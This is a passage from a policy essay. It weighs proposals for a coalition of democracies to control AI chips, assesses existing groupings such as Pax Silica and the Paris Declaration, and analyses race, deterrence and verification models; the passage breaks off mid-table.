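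The participants made about 750 commitments, mainly on corruption, human rights and resisting authoritarianism. Governments wrote their own, so they could promise what they already planned to do, and the summit could not enforce them. The United States co-hosted the second summit, in March 2023, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia. The hosts invited about 120 governments, but only a little over 70 endorsed the declaration, some with reservations. South Korea hosted the third and last summit in March 2024, with AI among its main themes, and its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law nine months later.

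Smaller groups achieved more. At the first summit, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway began working on export controls to keep surveillance technology from governments that would abuse it. By the second, about two dozen governments had accepted a voluntary code of conduct. Eleven also promised to limit the misuse of commercial spyware, and six more joined them in Seoul. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, was not among the 17. These agreements were modest, but they covered goods that their members could withhold, and they did not need 100 governments to agree.

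### What control of chips would change

Members of the Community of Democracies gained little except prestige. Daalder, Lindsay and McCain understood this and proposed giving members access to one another's markets, but that would have required dozens of countries to change their trade laws, often against the wishes of their own industries. Advanced chips are easier to use as a reward, because a few governments already control who can buy them and a country they refuse has few other suppliers.

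A large enough reward can change how governments behave. Eastern European countries rewrote their laws and reformed their courts to join the European Union, which is why the Concert's supporters cited the EU so often. The EU could withhold money and access to its markets until a candidate had made the changes. It lost much of that power once a country joined, as Hungary showed, and an AI coalition would also lose some of its power once it had handed over its chips.

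The coalition could also work with far fewer members. The Concert needed Brazil, India and South Africa because its claim to act without the UN depended on representing democracies everywhere. A coalition to control chips mainly needs the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It could still deny chips to China if Brazil or South Africa were indifferent, though their indifference would weaken any claim to act for the world's democracies.

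The closest precedent for such a coalition, a committee known as CoCom, did not require its members to be democracies. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to coordinate their controls on technology exports to the communist bloc. Portugal belonged to it for two decades under a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member under its military junta. Some restricted technology still reached the Soviet Union, most famously when a subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian state company sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. But CoCom lasted 45 years because its members feared the same enemy and controlled goods it wanted.

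Scarcity would make other problems worse. Governments quarrelled over invitations to Biden's summit even though an invitation brought few benefits. They would fight much harder over access to frontier chips, and the founders would be more tempted to favour their friends. Members would also compete among themselves. A country that removes a tariff on Brazilian goods can do the same for Indian goods, but a chip that goes to a data centre in Texas cannot also go to one in Mumbai, so members would have to decide whose needs came first when supplies ran short.

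Controlling chips would not make democracies agree about China either. Lindsay thought a concert of democracies would fail if it tried to contain China, and Amodei's plan centres on denying China chips. The main chip suppliers may cooperate because of American pressure and their dependence on American military protection, but a league of democracies was supposed to rest on shared values. Carothers's point about needing autocracies also applies, since a coalition cannot prevent accidents or misuse involving Chinese models without some cooperation from Beijing. The coalition would also depend on who is US president, as the summits depended on Biden, and a future president could abandon it.

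Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for holding states to account might be more useful now than it was in 2004. Under it, a member that wanted to use its AI advantage against another state would present its evidence first and accept an outside review afterwards. Only the coalition's chip suppliers could press the United States to follow these rules, and Amodei's June 2026 plan contains no such rules for any member.

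## Do the AI coalitions that exist choose members by form of government?

Since January 2025 the United States has tried several ways of deciding which countries receive advanced AI technology or help supply it, and other governments have formed groups to manage AI's risks. None of these arrangements has required members to be democracies. Some include only democracies, but others have admitted Gulf monarchies. The counts below treat a country as a democracy if Freedom House rates it Free, a rating held by just under 90 countries. Using V-Dem's loose test would change the totals by only one or two.

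### A top tier made up of democracies

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to a coalition of democracies. It sorted the world into three tiers, with the United States and 18 partners at the top: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies could send advanced chips there with few restrictions. About two dozen countries in the bottom tier, including China and Russia, could get almost none.

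Every other country was in the middle tier and could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. That is roughly enough to train one frontier model in eight weeks, with none left over to run it for users. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the United States, and companies that met American security standards could obtain more.

All 18 partners are rated Free, but so are nearly 70 of the countries in the middle tier. The rule put Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel in that tier with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members and 12 of America's 31 NATO allies were in the top tier. The Commerce Department chose partners that it trusted to keep chips from being diverted and to use AI in ways that served shared security interests, and a thoroughly democratic government could fail to meet those criteria.

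The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. One of its complaints was that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

### Chips for the Gulf and American AI for export

President Trump was in Riyadh that day, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Two days later the United States and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Under a preliminary agreement described in press reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the diffusion rule would normally have allowed it over three years. The Emirati company G42 would get about a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the country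 would get the rest.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave its first large approvals to Gulf companies, letting G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Freedom House rates both monarchies Not Free. In return for its wider partnership with Washington, the UAE promised to align its security rules with America's and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. American officials argued that the Gulf states would buy from Huawei if they could not buy from America.

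Trump set up the American AI exports programme in July 2025 to spread American AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and they name the countries they want to serve. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can seek government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme has customers instead of members. Export controls still apply, but the buyer's form of government is not a criterion.

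### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a standing AI coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven initial signatories of its declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, India in February, and the EU in June.

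ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Counts vary slightly because the Netherlands began as a non-signing partner and the EU signed alongside some of its own members. Including the Netherlands, there are 26 member states. Freedom House rates 18 of them Free, five Partly Free (El Salvador, India, Paraguay, the Philippines and Singapore) and three Not Free (Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE). About 70 Free countries are not members.

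In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and seek suppliers "committed to fair market practices". The text does not mention democracy, elections or human rights. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also refers to "trusted allies and partners". Some journalists have described the members as democratic. *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026), in the Indian magazine *Open*, called them "trusted democratic partners" a month after Qatar and the UAE, neither of which is a democracy, had joined.

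Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the declaration as non-binding. In November 2026, the United States began requiring chip licences for five countries, including Singapore, a founding member.

The funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results and warned that it would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits.

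At a summit in June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The coalition Amodei proposed the same month is quite different, because its members would have to adopt compatible safety rules.

On 15 November, ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology and of infrastructure such as ports and power systems. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the ten were Free. They proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and technology security. But they adopted no common list of controlled technologies and no binding restrictions on exports to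 China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The article cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups. The complaint about exclusion has some merit, since the group exists largely to reduce dependence on China. But the group includes two Gulf monarchies, so it does not choose its members by ideology.

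### Groups formed to manage risk

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI. All seven countries are Free, but they did not choose one another for this purpose, because the group's membership has hardly changed since the 1970s. France, which held the presidency, issued a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a joint declaration. It covered cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and it called on G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents.

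The G7 digital ministers mostly wanted to build on existing work, including a voluntary scheme in which 31 organisations now report on how they develop AI. They also considered creating a high-level group to respond to serious developments that affect several fields, but did not decide to do so. A Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea were invited only to a separate discussion about protecting young people online. South Korea was therefore not part of the talks on AI security, despite its place in the chip supply chain.

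The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 had more varied signatories. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Seven are Free, Sierra Leone is Partly Free, and Bahrain, a monarchy, is Not Free. The United States did not sign, but nine companies did, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

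The signatories agreed to develop common methods for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. It also does not require governments to renounce AI-powered repression, so Bahrain could sign without changing how it treats its citizens.

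Bahrain had already joined the American-led statement in June, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). It could endorse light regulation in Washington and then "rigorous safety standards" in Paris less than five months later because neither text obliged it to do much.

| Grouping | Members | Basis for choosing them | What members receive | Members rated Free | Free countries left out |
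|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule's top tier, January 2025 | 18 partners | Trust to prevent diversion; shared security interests | Advanced chips without a national limit | 18 of 18 | About 70 |
| Gulf chip agreements, since May 2025 | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Investment and security commitments | Licences for advanced chips | 0 of 2 | Not applicable |
| American AI exports programme, since July 2025 | No fixed membership | Companies propose the buyers | AI packages, possibly with US finance | Not applicable | Not applicable |
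| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | 26 states and the EU | "Trusted partners" | Joint projects and possible investment | 18 of 26 | About 70 |
| G7 talks on AI security, October 2026 | Seven states and the EU | Existing G7 membership | Coordination on risks and incidents | 7 of 7 | About 80 |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Willingness to sign | Shared testing methods and warnings | 7 of 9 | About 80 |

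### What does predict membership

Free countries are still more likely than others to belong to Pax Silica. About one in five are members, compared with roughly one in 13 of the rest. But rich countries with advanced industries tend to be democracies, so a coalition that chose members only for their industries would also include many democracies.

Supply-chain position explains why most of the founding members were included. A researcher at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea were included for semiconductors, Australia for critical minerals, Britain for standards and intelligence, and Israel for advanced AI and defence technology. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the entry criteria were unclear but thought most founders qualified because they controlled something the AI industry could not easily replace. Taiwan, the obvious exception,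 is only an observer, probably because the United States and most other members do not recognise it as a state.

Money and energy explain why the Gulf states are members. Qatar and the UAE make no advanced chips, but they have cheap power and large sovereign wealth funds. Bean lists the Emirati fund Mubadala among the proposed investors in Pax Silica, along with Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek. Among the other members, Chile and Argentina offer lithium, Kazakhstan offers uranium and other minerals, and Panama offers its canal.

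El Salvador is harder to explain this way. It joined in June 2026 with Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Paraguay. All six had right-leaning governments, most of them on good terms with Trump. Brazil is not a member, though it is rated Free and has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths. Trump imposed heavy tariffs on it in 2025 over the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro. Canada is also rated Free and has plenty of minerals, but it is only an observer. These cases suggest that relations with Washington matter, though there are too few members to separate politics from economics with confidence.

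Close alignment is not essential, however. Reuters' *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026) reported that Italy would join even though its prime minister was quarrelling with the American president. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the rival body that China leads. Washington seems to want useful partners that will work with American technology. Asia Society reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States instead.

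Estonia shows that democracy counts for little without such advantages. Freedom House rates it among the freest countries, and it is a NATO ally with a strong technology sector. It became an observer on 25 June (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Kazakhstan, which has never held an election that international monitors judged free and fair, became a full member the next day.

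### Has anyone tried a democracy test?

None of this refutes the proposal that democracies should lead. Pax Silica is meant to secure supplies, the exports programme is meant to sell American products, and the Paris signatories wanted to make models safer. Amodei's argument is about who can be trusted with great power, and it isn't wrong just because governments ignore it. His June 2026 version is also untried, since no existing group requires its members to adopt safeguards against repression.

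The record is better evidence about whether governments would use such a test. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have very different views of democracy abroad, but neither made it the rule for sorting countries. Biden hosted two Summits for Democracy, yet his administration sorted countries by the risk that they would leak chips. Trump has little interest in promoting democracy, and his administration sorts countries by what they can contribute.

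They may have declined to apply a democracy test because they did not care enough about it or because it would have meant giving up too much. The difference matters for the proposal because a future president could care more. The inclusion of Kazakhstan and El Salvador suggests indifference, since the United States could build frontier AI without either. The inclusion of the Gulf states suggests that a test would have meant giving up too much, since they can pay for enormous data centres and power them quickly, while American projects often wait years for a grid connection.

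A coalition that turned autocracies away would lose little of its chip supply, since the diffusion rule's top tier included all the main foreign chip suppliers. It would have more trouble replacing the Gulf's money and electricity, and might have to build more slowly. To seriously test the idea of admitting only democracies, a coalition would have to turn down a rich autocracy that wanted to join. The diffusion rule would have taken a weaker step by limiting the Gulf's access to chips, but it would have limited Poland's access too.

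## Can the coalition gain a decisive lead without a dangerous race?

A coalition with the right members would still need a much longer lead than the United States has now. Most 2026 estimates put the American lead at four to eight months, and Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months by 2028. The coalition would have to lengthen the lead without starting a war or a race in which both sides neglect safety.

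### Could the lead grow to 12 or 24 months?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy but too few chips, and that they keep up only through smuggling, renting chips abroad and distillation. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. It also cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

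If the compute used to train the best models grows fourfold a year, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's compute would be about 21 months behind, which is within Anthropic's range. But this assumes that Chinese developers get no more out of each chip than Americans do and learn nothing from American models or published research.

The record since 2023 suggests that a decisive lead would be hard to keep. The American lead has been as long as 14 months in that period, according to Epoch AI, but Chinese developers later closed much of it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched recent American reasoning models. In response, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, by a philosopher and a law scholar (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), recommended collaboration instead of a race. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10%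 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These percentages are a poor measure of how much a lead is worth, but they do show that the gap was narrowing.

When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, soon found that it was far behind the best American models at hacking but well ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking only a month before. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average.

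Kimi K3 may also support Anthropic's argument. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, China is catching up partly through access that American companies can restrict.

Since November 2026 the United States has been trying much of what Anthropic recommended. The new rule on remote computing and the companies' defences against distillation are delaying flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Tencent has said its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028 (EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026)). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under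 threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

A nine-month lead would be longer than the recent average but short of Anthropic's minimum. If the controls hold, their effects could build up, so a lead of about a year seems achievable. A 24-month lead would be much longer than any that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, and it would have to last through smuggling, better Chinese chips and changes of government in Washington.

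### How long a lead would be decisive?

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If, for example, systems doubled in some useful ability every six months, a 12-month lead would make the leader's systems four times as capable as its rival's. If AI took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make them about 4,000 times as capable.

Aschenbrenner expects something like the faster case, and thinks whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects the slower case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. Researchers will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will still have to make things, so he doubts that any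 single moment will let one country dominate the rest.

Other RAND researchers question whether the country with the best model will win. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries that lose the sprint for better models could pull ahead later if they are more resilient. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. By that measure, a country whose models are a year behind could still gain more from AI than the leader.

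A military lead would also take time to build. If both sides needed three years to turn a new model into working weapons, a one-year lead in models would give the coalition one year with better weapons. Unless its lead kept growing, it would have to use that year to coerce a nuclear-armed China or lose the advantage. At today's pace, a lead of 12 to 24 months would probably be valuable but not decisive. It could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but developers would also be most likely to lose control of AI then.

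### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark objects to the entente strategy because he thinks it would lead to a loss of control over AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the race to human-level AI is not an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, but a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes. His reason is that researchers are closer to building such a system than to controlling it. In his view, an American dash would almost certainly provoke a Chinese one, and both sides would neglect safety to win.

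Tegmark would develop only "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and companies could sell any tool that met them. Developers of human-level AI would first have to show, with numbers, that they could control it. Tegmark's model for such proof is nuclear reactors, whose yearly risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001%. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then align their standards and press other countries to do the same.

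This plan does not require either government to trust the other at the start. But it works only if both believe the danger is as great as Tegmark thinks it is. A government that thought it could control human-level AI would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. It is also hard to say which systems are tools. Kimi K3 is a commercial model that people can direct, yet it has independently completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

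Defenders of a lead share much of Tegmark's fear but draw the opposite conclusion. Anthropic argues that when two countries are nearly tied, companies rush out models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate them, and that a large lead would relieve this pressure. Aschenbrenner similarly writes in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that only "a healthy lead" would leave a margin of error in the dangerous period around superintelligence.

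This answers Tegmark only if the coalition uses some of its lead for safety. Although American companies are ahead, they have weakened their promises to pause, and the November rule doesn't require them to use any extra months for testing.

The danger of a race also depends on how the coalition gets its lead. Scaling quickly, as Amodei proposed in 2024, speeds up the leader and so increases the danger Tegmark describes. Denying chips to China lengthens the lead without requiring American companies to speed up. Tegmark's criticism is therefore much stronger against the 2024 plan than against the June 2026 version, which dropped the instruction to scale quickly. But denying chips does not remove the danger, because a government that thinks it is about to fall permanently behind may tell its laboratories to take more risks.

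### What the race models show

Researchers have used game theory to study when competitors take such risks. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that choose how many safety precautions to take. In the model, the danger of a disaster depends on the teams' research ability, their hostility to one another and what they know about one another. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out that this model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' investments, and they build one that includes them.

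In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build human-level AI receives A, and the other receives the smaller amount B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to q. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, h, from accidents, misuse or conflict. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, when:

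(0.5 − q) × (A − B) > h

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and q is 25%, so the left side is 20. The table shows what a country can expect when the harm is 10 and when it is 30.

| Harm (h) | Its own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Careful | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Careful | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both took care. When the harm is 30, neither gains by accelerating against a careful rival, so both can keep taking care. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, because it will suffer the harm either way.

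Talk of a decisive lead can make things worse by widening the gap between A and B. If Chinese leaders come to believe that finishing second means domination by a hostile coalition, B falls. Abraham and colleagues keep B above zero, but if B were −60, the left side would rise from 20 to 40, and a harm of 30 would no longer deter acceleration. An offer that made second place tolerable would raise B, provided Beijing believed it.

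The model also treats the two countries as equals, although the United States has more chips and a lead. It assumes that they agree about the risks and that acceleration by one does as much harm as acceleration by both. It therefore can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. But it does show that fear of the technology is not enough to stop a race, because each side also needs a reason to believe the other is holding back.

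*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also uses game theory and argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they conclude that such a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. The last risk is a particular problem for a coalition that races to protect democracy. Abraham and colleagues place the paper among several that recommend an international body, modelled on Cold War arms control, to check compliance and penalise cheating.

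### Would China let the coalition win?

A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear being conquered by whoever controlled it, or harmed by it if nobody did. They would therefore sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. States would expect this, so none would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

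*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, divides the deterrence argument into three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, so it acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. If any step fails, the deterrent fails. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept much of the coalition's programme, because they want the United States to stay competitive and keep advanced chips from spreading, but they object to using it to gain a monopoly.

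In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat of sabotage would work. They argued that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and nobody knows what level of AI ability should trigger an attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a false alarm could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Mazarr repeats these main reasons in a later essay.

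Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answered that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. That may be fair about who is to blame, but it does not make the threat more credible or a crisis less dangerous.

Both views count against openly seeking a decisive lead. China can block the plan if sabotage works, and even if it doesn't, Chinese leaders who believe they are running out of time may still try it, or something worse. The coalition is also vulnerable outside its American data centres, because most of its advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast.

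Mazarr sees no sign that Chinese officials now expect a sudden and total defeat. He proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium" to keep it that way. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its society against AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control. It would also disperse and harden its data centres so that no attacker could hope to disable them all in one strike.

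Frelinger and Mueller want similar protection in their Rideout strategy, along with ways to counter new weapons that an adversary develops with AI, but they would not try to slow AI's progress. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, add that people need stable relations between competing states before they can build the institutions that would keep them in control of AI. None of these RAND proposals requires a decisive lead, so a coalition of democracies could adopt all of them while aiming only to avoid falling behind. The proposals offer much less to someone whose main fear is that autocracies will use AI against their own citizens.

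### Racing and restraint compared

A simple calculation illustrates what each side of this dispute has to believe, although nobody can measure its inputs reliably. It assigns a loss of 1 to a catastrophe, such as permanent loss of control over AI, and a loss of L to lasting autocratic dominance. If L is 0.8, autocratic dominance is four-fifths as bad as the catastrophe.

If the coalition races, there is a chance x of catastrophe. If the world avoids one, the coalition wins with probability s, and an autocracy wins otherwise. The expected loss is:

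x + (1 − x)(1 − s)L

If both sides agree to hold back, there is a smaller chance y of catastrophe. If the world avoids one, there is still a chance c that the autocracy cheats and gains dominance. The expected loss is:

y + (1 − y)cL

If x = 0.15, s = 0.8, L = 0.8 and y = 0.05, racing has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.286. Restraint has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.76c, so it is better only if c is below about 0.31. Changing one input at a time moves that threshold considerably.

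| Assumption changed | Restraint is better if c is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| A large lead makes racing as safe as restraint (x = 0.05) | 0.20 |
| Racing is more dangerous (x = 0.25) | 0.42 |
| The coalition has only an even chance of winning (s = 0.5) | 0.58 |
| Autocratic dominance is much less bad than catastrophe (L = 0.2) | 0.71 |

Tegmark would put x far above 0.15, which would make restraint attractive even if cheating is likely. Anthropic in effect argues that a long lead lowers x and raises s. If racing is no more dangerous than restraint, restraint is better only if cheating is less likely than losing the race to bring autocratic dominance.

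The calculation is too favorable to racing in one respect, because it assigns no loss to a coalition victory. If victory carried an expected loss of 0.1 because the winners might abuse their power, the threshold would rise from 0.31 to 0.40. The calculation also omits the possibility of a war over the race, which would weaken the case for racing, and the cures and economic growth that restraint would delay, which would strengthen it.

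### Why so much depends on verification

c is the product of three probabilities: that the autocracy cheats, that nobody finds out in time, and that the cheating then brings it dominance. If these are 60%, 80% and 70%, c is about 0.34 and racing is slightly better. If inspectors cut the chance of missing the cheating from 80% to 20%, c falls to about 0.08. The expected loss from restraint is then 0.11, well under half the loss from racing. People who agree about the dangers of AI and the evils of autocracy could therefore still disagree about racing because they disagree about whether inspectors would catch a secret project.

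Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument. When the two countries they consider choose repeatedly over many years, each can keep the other careful by threatening to accelerate if it cheats, but this threat doesn't work if cheating stays hidden.

Training a frontier model currently takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it difficult to do in secret. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and check what the largest clusters are doing. But smuggled chips don't appear on official lists, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a model, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. Inspections would also have to be mutual. American companies would have to let foreign inspectors near systems whose weights they guard closely, and the US government would have to let them near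 military projects.

Export controls can also both help and hinder verification. They limit the compute available for a secret project, but in response Chinese companies learn to hide what they have. Anthropic believes that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States had a large advantage, since it would have more to bargain with. But Beijing may see a freeze while the United States is far ahead as a promise to stay behind, and refuse.

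A modest lead could still make restraint safer, because it gives the coalition time to react. If the coalition were eight months ahead when both sides stopped, and inspectors took four months to discover a secret project, the coalition would have about four months to respond before the cheater caught up. It would need a much shorter lead to hold back safely than to dominate China.

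## Why would states outside the coalition accept its offer?

Even with a long lead, the coalition would need help from other governments. It would ask them to keep advanced chips away from China and adopt its safety rules and, in Amodei's 2024 version of the proposal, to support the spread of democracy. Many of the benefits it offers in return would arrive years later, after those governments had done their part. Before accepting, they would want to know why the coalition would still provide those benefits.

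### Why a lead weakens the promise

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. In 1939, for example, Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the stronger position this would give him to demand more. The two countries then fought a destructive war that both had wanted to avoid.

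Even if two governments understand each other's motives perfectly, nobody can make the stronger one keep its word later. Powell (2006) showed that this problem lies behind several causes of war, including disputes over anything that affects the two sides' future bargaining power. Access to AI clearly affects that power. A country that joined the coalition would help it pull ahead of China, and if the country also turned away Chinese suppliers, it would have fewer alternatives the next time the coalition wanted something from it.

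As the coalition's lead grows, it has less reason to keep its promise to share AI. Suppose that the coalition gives up 3 units of benefit by sharing AI with a country and gets 5 from the country's cooperation. It gains 2 by keeping its promise. If its lead then grows so large that the same cooperation is worth only 1, the coalition is better off by 2 if it breaks the promise.

Powerful AI might also reduce how much the coalition loses by sharing. If that loss fell from 3 to 0.5, the coalition would still gain by keeping its promise. This could easily happen with new medicines or access to older models, but it is less likely with frontier chips while they are scarce. The coalition might also withhold something it could easily share to extract a concession.

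In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two difficulties. Penalties that matter to the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it much richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, either because new people took office or because gaining great power changed the people already there.

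Both difficulties apply to a promise of benefits. Concern for its reputation might still restrain the United States, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, especially if they gained from it, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them.

### When joining is worth the risk

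A simple condition shows what an outside state has to weigh. Let q be the chance that the coalition keeps its promise, B the value of membership if it does, R what the state is left with if it doesn't, and E the value of staying out. The state does better by joining if:

qB + (1 − q)R > E

The numbers in this table are illustrative. In the first case, B is 10, R is 2 and E is 6, so the state should join only if it thinks the coalition is more likely than not to keep its word.

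| Case | B | R | E | Join if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
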